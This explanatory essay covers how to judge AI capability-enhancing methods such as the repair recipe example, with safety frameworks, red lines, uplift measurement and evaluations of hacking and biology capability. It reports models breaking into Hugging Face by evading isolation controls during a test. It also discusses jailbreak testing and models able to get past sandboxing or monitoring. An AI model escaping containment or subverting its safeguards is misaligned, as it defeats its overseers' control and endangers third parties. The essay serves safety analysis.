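# Judging whether a method that makes AI systems more capable is acceptable, given its safeguards and its use

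## What is being judged

A capability-enhancing method is any technique that lets an AI system do more, or do the same things better. Developers apply some of these methods while training a model and others afterwards, for instance by connecting the model to tools. Many of these methods can enable harm as well as good. For example, a technique that makes a model better at repairing software can also make it better at breaking into software. Companies, governments and outside researchers therefore have to judge when a technique is acceptable, which also depends on the model's safeguards and who will use it. The same training run might be fine for a model that twenty vetted engineers use on an isolated network, but a bad idea for a model that anybody can download.

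### How developers raise capability

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a general-purpose model as a series of stages, and each stage offers its own way to raise capability.

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) until it picks up patterns in them. A network that has seen enough Romantic poetry can recognize a new poem in that style and write one. Most progress over the past decade came from pretraining at a larger scale. A leading run now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

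Developers also choose the training data. *SWE-Master* (2026), an open-source project that trains models to fix software, filtered its example solutions by format and selected them by difficulty, which made training work substantially better. Developers can also select data to lower a capability on purpose. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cut hacking data from the model's training data before releasing the weights.

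Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images so that it reads scans better. In a variant called distillation, the examples are a stronger model's answers, and some researchers have got good results from as few as 1,000 of them.

In reinforcement learning nobody shows the model a correct answer. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights toward the attempts that scored well. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open model this way on 1,700 programming tasks that their employer, Surge AI, had built. For the 1,000 tasks that asked for a change to existing code, the score was:

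reward = (1 if every existing test still passes, otherwise 0) × (requested checks passed ÷ requested checks in total)

An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, and one that meets all 12 but breaks one old feature scores zero. Partial credit matters because the algorithm learns only from differences in score among the eight attempts at each task. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and scoring is all-or-nothing, all eight attempts get the same score about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸), and the algorithm learns nothing from them.

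After one pass through the training tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks the team tried. Its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line jobs, and from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real code repositories. When Mehta and colleagues read the records, they found that the original model had mostly known enough, but had dropped a requirement near the end or tested only what it had built. Training seems to have taught it to finish and check its work, which is useful well beyond the training tasks.

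The last group of methods leaves the weights alone and changes the scaffolding, or harness, which is the software around a model: its instructions, tools, memory and step limits. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had a second AI system read the records of failed attempts at repairing security flaws and rewrite the harness to address them. One model often got stuck, and once printed the same few lines of code 133 times in a row until it ran out of steps. The new harness interrupted such loops and made the model write down a hypothesis before each command. The model's success rate on SEC-bench, a set of real vulnerabilities, rose from 45.5% to 77.7%. Reinforcement learning on the same training pool needed 7.4 times as many attempts to reach the same rate. This is awkward for anyone assessing a model, because people who only have the finished product can still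 make it much more capable.

### Four separate decisions

"Should they use this method?" sounds like one question. In practice a developer makes at least four decisions:

- to use the method in training, which leaves a new model on the company's own servers;
- to run that model inside the company, on its own code, research or security work;
- to offer it to outside users, through an app or a programming interface;
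- to publish the method, or the weights, or both.

Approving one of these steps doesn't commit anyone to approving the next. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, and its staff spent weeks using it to search software for flaws. In April 2026 the company then offered it only to a handpicked group of technology and security firms, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It has not published the weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API in late October 2026 but promised the weights only for early November, as Maier noted at the time in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

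The difference between offering a model and publishing its weights is the largest of the three. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit their use, or switch it off. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the company cannot take them back.

Publishing a method gives others a way to make the capability, but they must supply the model and the computing power. Lbath and colleagues released their code and the finished harnesses, which readers can wrap around a model they already have. *CyberFactory* (2026) turns records of real vulnerabilities into training material. Its team released both the pipeline and a model trained with it, hoping to support research on defense.

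These distinctions are less clear for hosted models. A developer that offers a capability through a hosted model also gives some of it away, because outside users can collect the model's answers and distill them into a model of their own.

### Safeguards, red teams and dual use

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a capability less likely. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards by when they act. During training, developers can remove dangerous material from the data or teach the model to refuse certain requests. In the finished product, they can add classifiers, programs that flag or block suspicious requests and answers. After release, they can monitor use. Each of these sometimes fails, so developers combine them and hope that one catches what another misses.

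An access control is a technically enforced rule about who may use a capability and under what conditions, and it can stand in for other safeguards. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, records that the classifiers did not block any exchanges in the limited release because the users were trusted defenders. The protection in April therefore depended largely on who was given access. Anthropic planned to turn blocking on for future models with strong hacking skills that were on general release.

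To judge whether the safeguards are enough, an assessor needs a threat model, which is a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. For example, a criminal group with two competent programmers and a paid account might use the system to look for unpatched flaws in hospital software. A red team can test that scenario, whereas "hackers might misuse it" is too vague to test. A red team is a group of people whose job is to attack the system before real adversaries do, often by looking for requests that get past its refusals.

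"Dual use" has two meanings, and people mix them up. In export control, it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on such exports, and finds no international consensus on whether advanced AI falls under it. The broader meaning, common in biology, covers anything that people can use for good or harm. It suits AI better, since the threat may come from a criminal or a teenager as easily as from an army.

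Dual use also comes in degrees. *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, from the course provider BlueDot, describes a spectrum from work that researchers should do openly to work that may call for classification. Anthropic grades computer security work in a similar way in its system card (see the notes in *Section 3*). Finding vulnerabilities counts as dual use, because people do it constantly for good reasons. Developing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack, counts as high-risk dual use, although it is also part of a good security engineer's regular work.

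### Three senses of "permissible"

Someone who calls a method permissible may mean that it is legal, that it fits the developer's own policy, or that it is morally defensible. These three judgments often agree, so the cases where they differ are easy to miss.

The law can change while a model is in use. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took its two newest models down. Two weeks later, the department waived the license for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By the end of the month, it had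 lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of volatile policy. Until the waiver for employees, the rule had affected the decision to use a model in-house as well as the decision to offer it.

A developer's policy can be stricter than the law. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April on its own judgment, two months before the Commerce Department intervened. Many leading developers now have written frameworks, which typically set capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards). Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most such commitments remain voluntary. Because each company writes its own policy, it can comply fully with a weak one.

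Neither obeying the law nor following a company's own framework settles whether an action is right. If a company's framework covers only biological weapons and its country has no AI statute, it could publish a first-rate hacking model without breaking any rule that applies to it, but that would not make publication right. An action can also be unlawful without being morally wrong. Under the June order, sending Mythos 5 to a foreign hospital's security team without a license would have been unlawful, even if the hospital badly needed the help. Good intentions don't settle the question either. BlueDot describes a researcher who builds a test of dangerous abilities to argue for restricting them, and thereby produces something useful to the people she fears.

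### The running example

A single hypothetical case makes these distinctions easier to apply. Call it the repair recipe.

A company sells a strong coding model. Its researchers assemble several thousand tasks, each with a real program that has a security flaw, an input that triggers the flaw, and a set of hidden tests. The model has to find the cause and write a patch. The training system rebuilds the program, replays the input, runs the tests, and scores the attempt much as Mehta and colleagues did, with partial credit for progress and zero for breaking a feature that used to work. After training, the model is far better at finding and fixing flaws, including ones nobody had reported.

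The method is ordinary. Software repair suits reinforcement learning because a computer can often check a patch by compiling and running it, as the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) explains. Security flaws are harder because a reliable check is often missing, so the inputs that trigger them are the valuable part of the company's dataset.

A model that repairs a flaw has to locate it and work out which inputs reach it. An attacker starts with the same two steps, so the model in the example could help with attacks even though nobody trained it to attack anything. *EviRepair* (2026), a paper on repair agents, acknowledges in its ethics statement that techniques for reproducing and analyzing vulnerabilities can also be misused.

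Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model's hacking skills. They came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which helped the model both patch and exploit flaws. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

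Not every coding recipe spills over like this. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, compares related models on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system. Extra coding training sometimes clearly improved results and sometimes substantially worsened them, depending on whether the material taught the kind of reasoning the puzzles need. The repair recipe's spillover is assumed here, but a real developer would have to measure it.

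An assessor who has to decide about the repair recipe would need answers to at least these questions:

- How much better does the recipe make the model at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with the same model without it, and how hard did the testers try to bring that ability out?
- Who will use it for repair, and what misuse should a careful developer expect, from whom?
- Do the safeguards stop exploit work when a determined user pushes against them, and do they leave the repair work usable?
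- Should access go to everyone, to paying customers, or to a vetted list of defenders?
- If the company publishes the recipe or the weights and turns out to be wrong, what can it still do?
- What could go wrong during the training run or in-house use, before any customer sees the model?
- How much of this can attackers already do with other models and ordinary tools?
- Are the flaws that defenders would fix worth the risk that remains, and do the people who bear that risk get any of the benefit?
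- Who decides, and who is in a position to tell them no?

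## Why capability alone does not settle the question

The repair recipe makes a model better at breaking into software, yet a company might still be right to use it. The reasoning behind that view has four steps:

1. A capability causes harm only when four things come together: a system has the ability, someone or something has access to it, that person or system acts harmfully, and the defenses in the way fail.
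2. Safeguards and context can change the last three while the ability stays the same.
3. Two equally capable systems can therefore carry very different risks.
4. So a verdict has to cover a method together with its context.

The same repair model can pose very different risks depending on its safeguards and who can use it. In an invented example, one person in 10,000 would use the model to attack a hospital, and one attempt in 20 would succeed. If a million people have access, 100 of them try and about five succeed. A filter that stops nine in ten attempts would reduce the expected number of successful attacks to 0.5. Without the filter, limiting access to twenty engineers would reduce it to 0.0001, even if the company's vetting had no effect.

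### Testing the steps

The first step works well for deliberate attacks, as long as it keeps the word "something". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A threat model that listed only human attackers would have missed this. The first step also leaves out some harms. If a company announces a breakthrough and its rivals cut corners to catch up, people may suffer even though nobody misused the company's model.

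Decent evidence supports the second step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares a new model, Astra, with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. It also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's refusals), while Sol refused 59%. In a second set of tests, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. So harmful behavior fell even though ability rose. However, OpenAI designed the second set around the Hugging Face break-in, and a good score on a known kind of failure may be weak evidence about a new kind.

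The weak point in the second step is that ability can affect the other three conditions. A model that is good at hacking may be able to hack its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, warns that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. In the invented example, the one-in-20 success rate would not stay the same as the model improved. People should therefore rely less on safeguards that worked for a weaker model as the model gets stronger.

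The third step follows from the arithmetic, but "different" doesn't mean "acceptable". If one successful attack could kill a million people, even 0.0001 expected attacks means 100 expected deaths.

But low capability can settle the question on its own. If a model can't find security flaws, nobody can misuse it to find them, however careless the company is. OpenAI relied on this argument for years. In April 2025 it wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or computer security. Once a model is capable enough to pose such risks, the argument no longer works, and the case for accepting the method has to rest on the safeguards and the context. Developers measure capability first to find out whether they need to make that case.

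### If-then commitments

Developers have turned this reasoning into if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations weren't ready. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the elements they share. Companies have good reason to decide these things early, because once a model is finished and has a launch date, everyone involved will want to conclude that its safeguards are adequate.

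OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

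| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
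| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the High capability level, the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it and must protect it from theft during development. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before its staff use it on a large scale. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even to develop the model, whether or not it plans a release. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

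To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolding. It then assesses the safeguards separately. The previous edition of OpenAI's framework repeated the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, but OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Such a test mostly shows how the model responds to plainly worded dangerous requests, and a serious attacker would also try other methods.

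For misuse, the framework allows three grounds for thinking that a route to severe harm is closed:

- **Robustness.** Users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. Red teams can measure how often they succeed with a given amount of resources.
- **Usage monitoring.** Software and staff catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI might check how many accounts a red team can open undetected, or how quickly it fixes a newly discovered jailbreak.
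- **Trust-based access.** The people who get the model won't use it for severe harm. Identity checks support this claim, and so does widening access in stages while watching for abuse.

Every plausible known route needs at least one of these. A company could therefore rely on trust alone, much as Anthropic did when it left its blocking classifiers off for the vetted users of Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a parallel list for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, and one possible claim on it is that the system gives the model no way to do damage.

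The framework also requires a new assessment when the context changes significantly. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of an existing model, or let customers fine-tune it, the earlier reports on its capabilities and safeguards might no longer apply. By November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company also required a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before employees could use it outside the research environment, and another before the public could.

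Astra was a real test of the conditional rule. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped its protections and ran commands on the computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. A small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access program. Other users would get a more restricted version, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A rule based only on capability could not have justified giving the two groups different access, since both would be using the same underlying model.

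### How much is "sufficiently"?

At both thresholds, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique from April 2025, argues that this means almost nothing, because "sufficiently" would be the right word at any level of danger. The critique also finds the thresholds unclear, since High in biology could mean helping one novice in 10,000 to create a threat or helping all of them. It still considers the new edition an improvement, with a more sensible structure and more attention to models misbehaving inside the company.

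Astra's test results show why the criticism matters. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, 8.5% of the requests got past the model's own refusals. The classifiers behind the model may catch nearly all of those, or the few they miss may be the worst ones. The framework gives no figure to compare with the 8.5%, so a reader can't tell whether that result passes or fails.

In its framework, OpenAI tells staff to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level that it must reach, so the company may well have figures internally. Any number published in 2025 would also have been a guess about attacks that nobody had seen. But outsiders still can't know beforehand which result would stop a release, which removes much of the value of committing early. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated context, would at least open the reasoning to criticism.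 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such cases as something OpenAI is building towards.

The "then" half of the commitment has also proved flexible. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework, and two weeks after that it declared the safeguards sufficient. The threshold did change what OpenAI did, including some costly delays to training. But the company was still working out what Critical required when it already had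 the model and wanted to release it, which an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent.

A company can also withdraw the commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. That is a serious argument, but it applies to almost any promise a company makes on its own. The OpenAI framework also has a clause about less careful rivals.

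### Red lines

Some people would refuse certain capabilities under any safeguards at all. They call these limits red lines, and they have two main reasons.

Safeguards protect only the copies of a model that a company controls. A thief who takes the weights escapes the company's monitoring and can train the refusals away. But the capability tends to last, because nobody can take back a technique once people know that it works and how to use it.

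The chance that safeguards will fail at least once grows over time. If a set of safeguards has a 2% chance of failing badly in any year, the chance of at least one such failure over 20 years is about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰). That might be tolerable for a model that helps people commit fraud, but not for one that helps people start a pandemic. For its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI describes a new biological agent that could kill millions of people, with few defenses available to society. Software flaws, however, can be patched, so it would be consistent to draw a red line in biology and use a conditional rule for hacking.

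OpenAI itself has moved some way towards limits on capability. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (reported by Faisal, 2026, in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than the framework, because a model's good behavior would not be enough to justify building it. But Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

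Defenders of the conditional approach can accept much of this. A red line around an ability is compatible with the four-step argument if no achievable safeguards or context would bring the risk low enough. The disagreement is then about how reliable safeguards are and how bad a failure would be. On both counts, the case for red lines seems strong for the worst biological threats and weaker elsewhere.

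A ban also poses practical difficulties, because developers have to be able to recognize the forbidden ability and avoid it without giving up too much else. Mythos Preview's hacking skills came with general progress in coding and reasoning, so a ban on such skills could rule out a lot of ordinary software work. The ability to design new pathogens is probably easier to separate from what most users need. If only one company adopts a ban, its competitors remain free to continue, which is a reason for all developers to share the same red lines.

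Refusing a capability also harms defenders. OpenAI argues that defenders have a short time in which AI can help them fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools. OpenAI sells such tools, so it has an interest in making this argument, but a ban would still deprive a hospital with unpatched software of help in fixing it.

### The Conscience Fallacy

Another objection is that the conditional approach lets the wrong party set the conditions. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, starts from an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable under current social values. Security, by contrast, means enforcing a policy that its owner wrote. Singhal argues that developers' frameworks provide security, which the developers call safety. The developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards.

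Singhal illustrates the difference with a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but whether anyone gets shot depends on the owner and on the laws, training and norms around gun ownership. Similarly, developers train a kind of conscience into a model through its data, people's rankings of its answers and written principles. But the model is only the most visible part of the system, and its conscience does not make the whole system safe. A model has only the information that reaches it in a conversation. In the repair example, it might refuse every open request for an exploit and still have no way to check whether the person asking for help with a patch owns the software.

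OpenAI's definition of severe harm illustrates the problem. An attack on a hospital that killed a dozen patients would fall far below the framework's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with smaller harms, but those patients would have had no say in where it set the threshold.

Singhal anticipates the reply that frameworks already consider deployment and remaining risk, so a model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start. Singhal agrees that they are, and accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary, but objects that the process also ends with the developer's own judgment. Singhal makes no claim about how well the safeguards work in practice.

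This leaves the four-step argument mostly intact. Singhal's claim that risk comes from a model together with the people and systems around it is close to the second step. Singhal's argument is a much stronger objection to a company that treats "we followed our framework" as proof that a risk is acceptable. Letting society decide would not by itself produce a threshold, though. Lawmakers would still need someone to measure the model and test its safeguards, and developers currently have most of the information.

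As a remedy, Singhal proposes letting developers register their training practices with a public authority, which would assess them against a recognized standard. Developers that kept their practices private would have to show, whenever someone reported a harm, that their model hadn't caused it. That would give them a strong incentive to disclose their practices, but even a blameless company might find it hard to prove that its model wasn't at fault.

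### Two rules for the repair recipe

Suppose a rule based only on capability forbids any model that reaches High in cybersecurity. The repair recipe might well produce such a model, and the company would then have to give it up even if only twenty vetted engineers would use it, on an isolated network. The flaws those engineers would have fixed would stay open to attackers who find them by other means. The rule could also forbid ordinary coding training that happened to improve hacking skills.

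The same rule can be too lenient. If the model scores just below High, the company can publish the weights. Someone could then add a better harness, as Lbath and colleagues did. The model might now be well over the threshold, with no monitoring and no way for the company to withdraw it.

A conditional rule would allow the isolated version, probably allow sales to vetted defenders with monitoring, and require much stronger evidence before a public launch. This fits the case better, but it works only if the conditions are sound and the company keeps to them. Six months later, the sales team might offer the model to every customer, citing an approval that covered only the twenty engineers. A classifier might fail to distinguish repair from attack because both begin with the same steps. A company eager to launch can also keep adding safeguards and retesting until its reviewers approve, which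 would not work under a fixed limit.

Publishing the weights removes most of what matters under the conditional rule, namely the choice of users, the monitoring and the refusals. This leaves the model's ability and any defenses its potential victims have, so the two rules lead to nearly the same judgment of the published version.

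## Measuring what the method adds

To judge the repair recipe, an assessor has to know how much it changes what people can do. The usual measure is uplift, the increase in someone's chance of causing harm, or of doing good, that an AI system brings over what they could do without it. For one person with a fixed goal, budget and deadline:

uplift = chance of success with the system − chance of success without it

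A person without the system still has search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and any other AI models they can get hold of.

Suppose a criminal group has a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with ordinary tools, 5% with the company's current model, and 8% with the same model after the repair recipe. The finished product raises the group's chance by six percentage points over ordinary tools, and the recipe accounts for three of them. The six points matter when the company decides whether to sell the model, and the three points matter when it decides whether to use the recipe.

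Researchers often report ratios instead. In this example the recipe multiplies the group's chances by 1.6. Ratios are easier to compare across settings, but they can make a small danger look large. A tenfold increase in a one-in-a-million chance is still one in 100,000. To estimate how many extra attacks would succeed, an assessor has to multiply the difference in chances, not the ratio, by the number of people who would try.

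The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the measured uplift from shrinking just because good models have become common. But the measurement then includes everything AI has added since that year, so a company must also compare against its own previous model to find out what its next training run adds.

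### Three kinds of evidence

Evaluators estimate these chances with benchmarks, realistic task environments and controlled trials with people, because measuring the chances directly would mean letting criminals attack hospitals.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring them. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, so they are the best way to isolate a method's effect. The company runs the same tests on the same model with and without the method. But the measured gain depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether a model can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether it can carry out an attack from planning to finish.

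| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra is four and a half times as good as Sol, about twice as good, or no better, depending on the row. Both models did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

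Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On a third set of short, well-defined tasks, Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, so later models have little room to score higher. Claude Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. If the company tested the repair recipe on CyBench with a model that strong, it would measure no gain even if the recipe made the model more capable.

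In a realistic environment the system has to do a whole job, including recovering from its own mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that a model has to break into step by step. Success on a range is much stronger evidence that a model can combine separate skills into an attack than a benchmark score is. But AISI notes that its ranges have lacked features of well-defended real networks, such as active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. Ranges also usually test the model alone, so they can't show how much it would help a skilled human attacker.

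Only a controlled trial measures uplift as defined above. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. But these trials are slow and expensive, and usually test volunteers on safe stand-ins for the dangerous task.

Some studies fall between these types. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people benchmark questions and computer-based tasks in biology. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and knew some Python, attempted the coding tasks, usually one each. A study like this can show whether AI helps novices get the right answer, but not whether they can do lab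 work such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

Which evidence counts most depends on how much of the work a human would do. If a model can carry out a hacking operation from start to finish, the person supplies little more than a goal and money, and a test on a cyber range comes close to measuring what would happen in a real attack. Making a virus requires physical work and equipment, so a laboratory trial provides much stronger evidence than a quiz.

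### The hardest simulated network

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no intentionally planted way in. Without a planted flaw, a solver can't assume there is something to find.

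AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both models had broken in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

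Three conditions limit what follows from this for real deployment:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore describes what the models can do, and AISI itself warns that it does not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in the public product. It is more relevant to somebody who steals the weights or gets past the safeguards.
- No security team was watching. A real team might have noticed the intrusion within five hours and cut it off. A hospital with nobody on duty at night might not have.
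- A setup error gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. Real attackers sometimes buy or steal a way in, so this isn't absurd, but the perfect score doesn't apply to an attacker who starts from nothing.

The number of runs is another limit. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest that the model's true success rate on this network, under these conditions, is above about 78% (0.78¹² is roughly 0.05). But all twelve attempts were on the same network, so a hundred more runs there would be little help in predicting how the model would do against a different company with different software.

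The result is still alarming because it shows that a model can get into a network that people had deliberately hardened, at a price almost any criminal could afford. That is close to one of the abilities OpenAI uses to define a Critical model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

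Nobody can tell from the test how likely it is that a customer of the public product could break into a real company. That would require separate evidence about how often the safeguards fail and how quickly defenders react. For the repair recipe, the most useful part of AISI's design is the comparison with Sol. A company could likewise run its model on the same range before and after the training, and the difference would be informative even if the range was easier than real life.

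### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of AI assistance in hands-on biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

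Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person with AI had succeeded, both groups would have had five successes.

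This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

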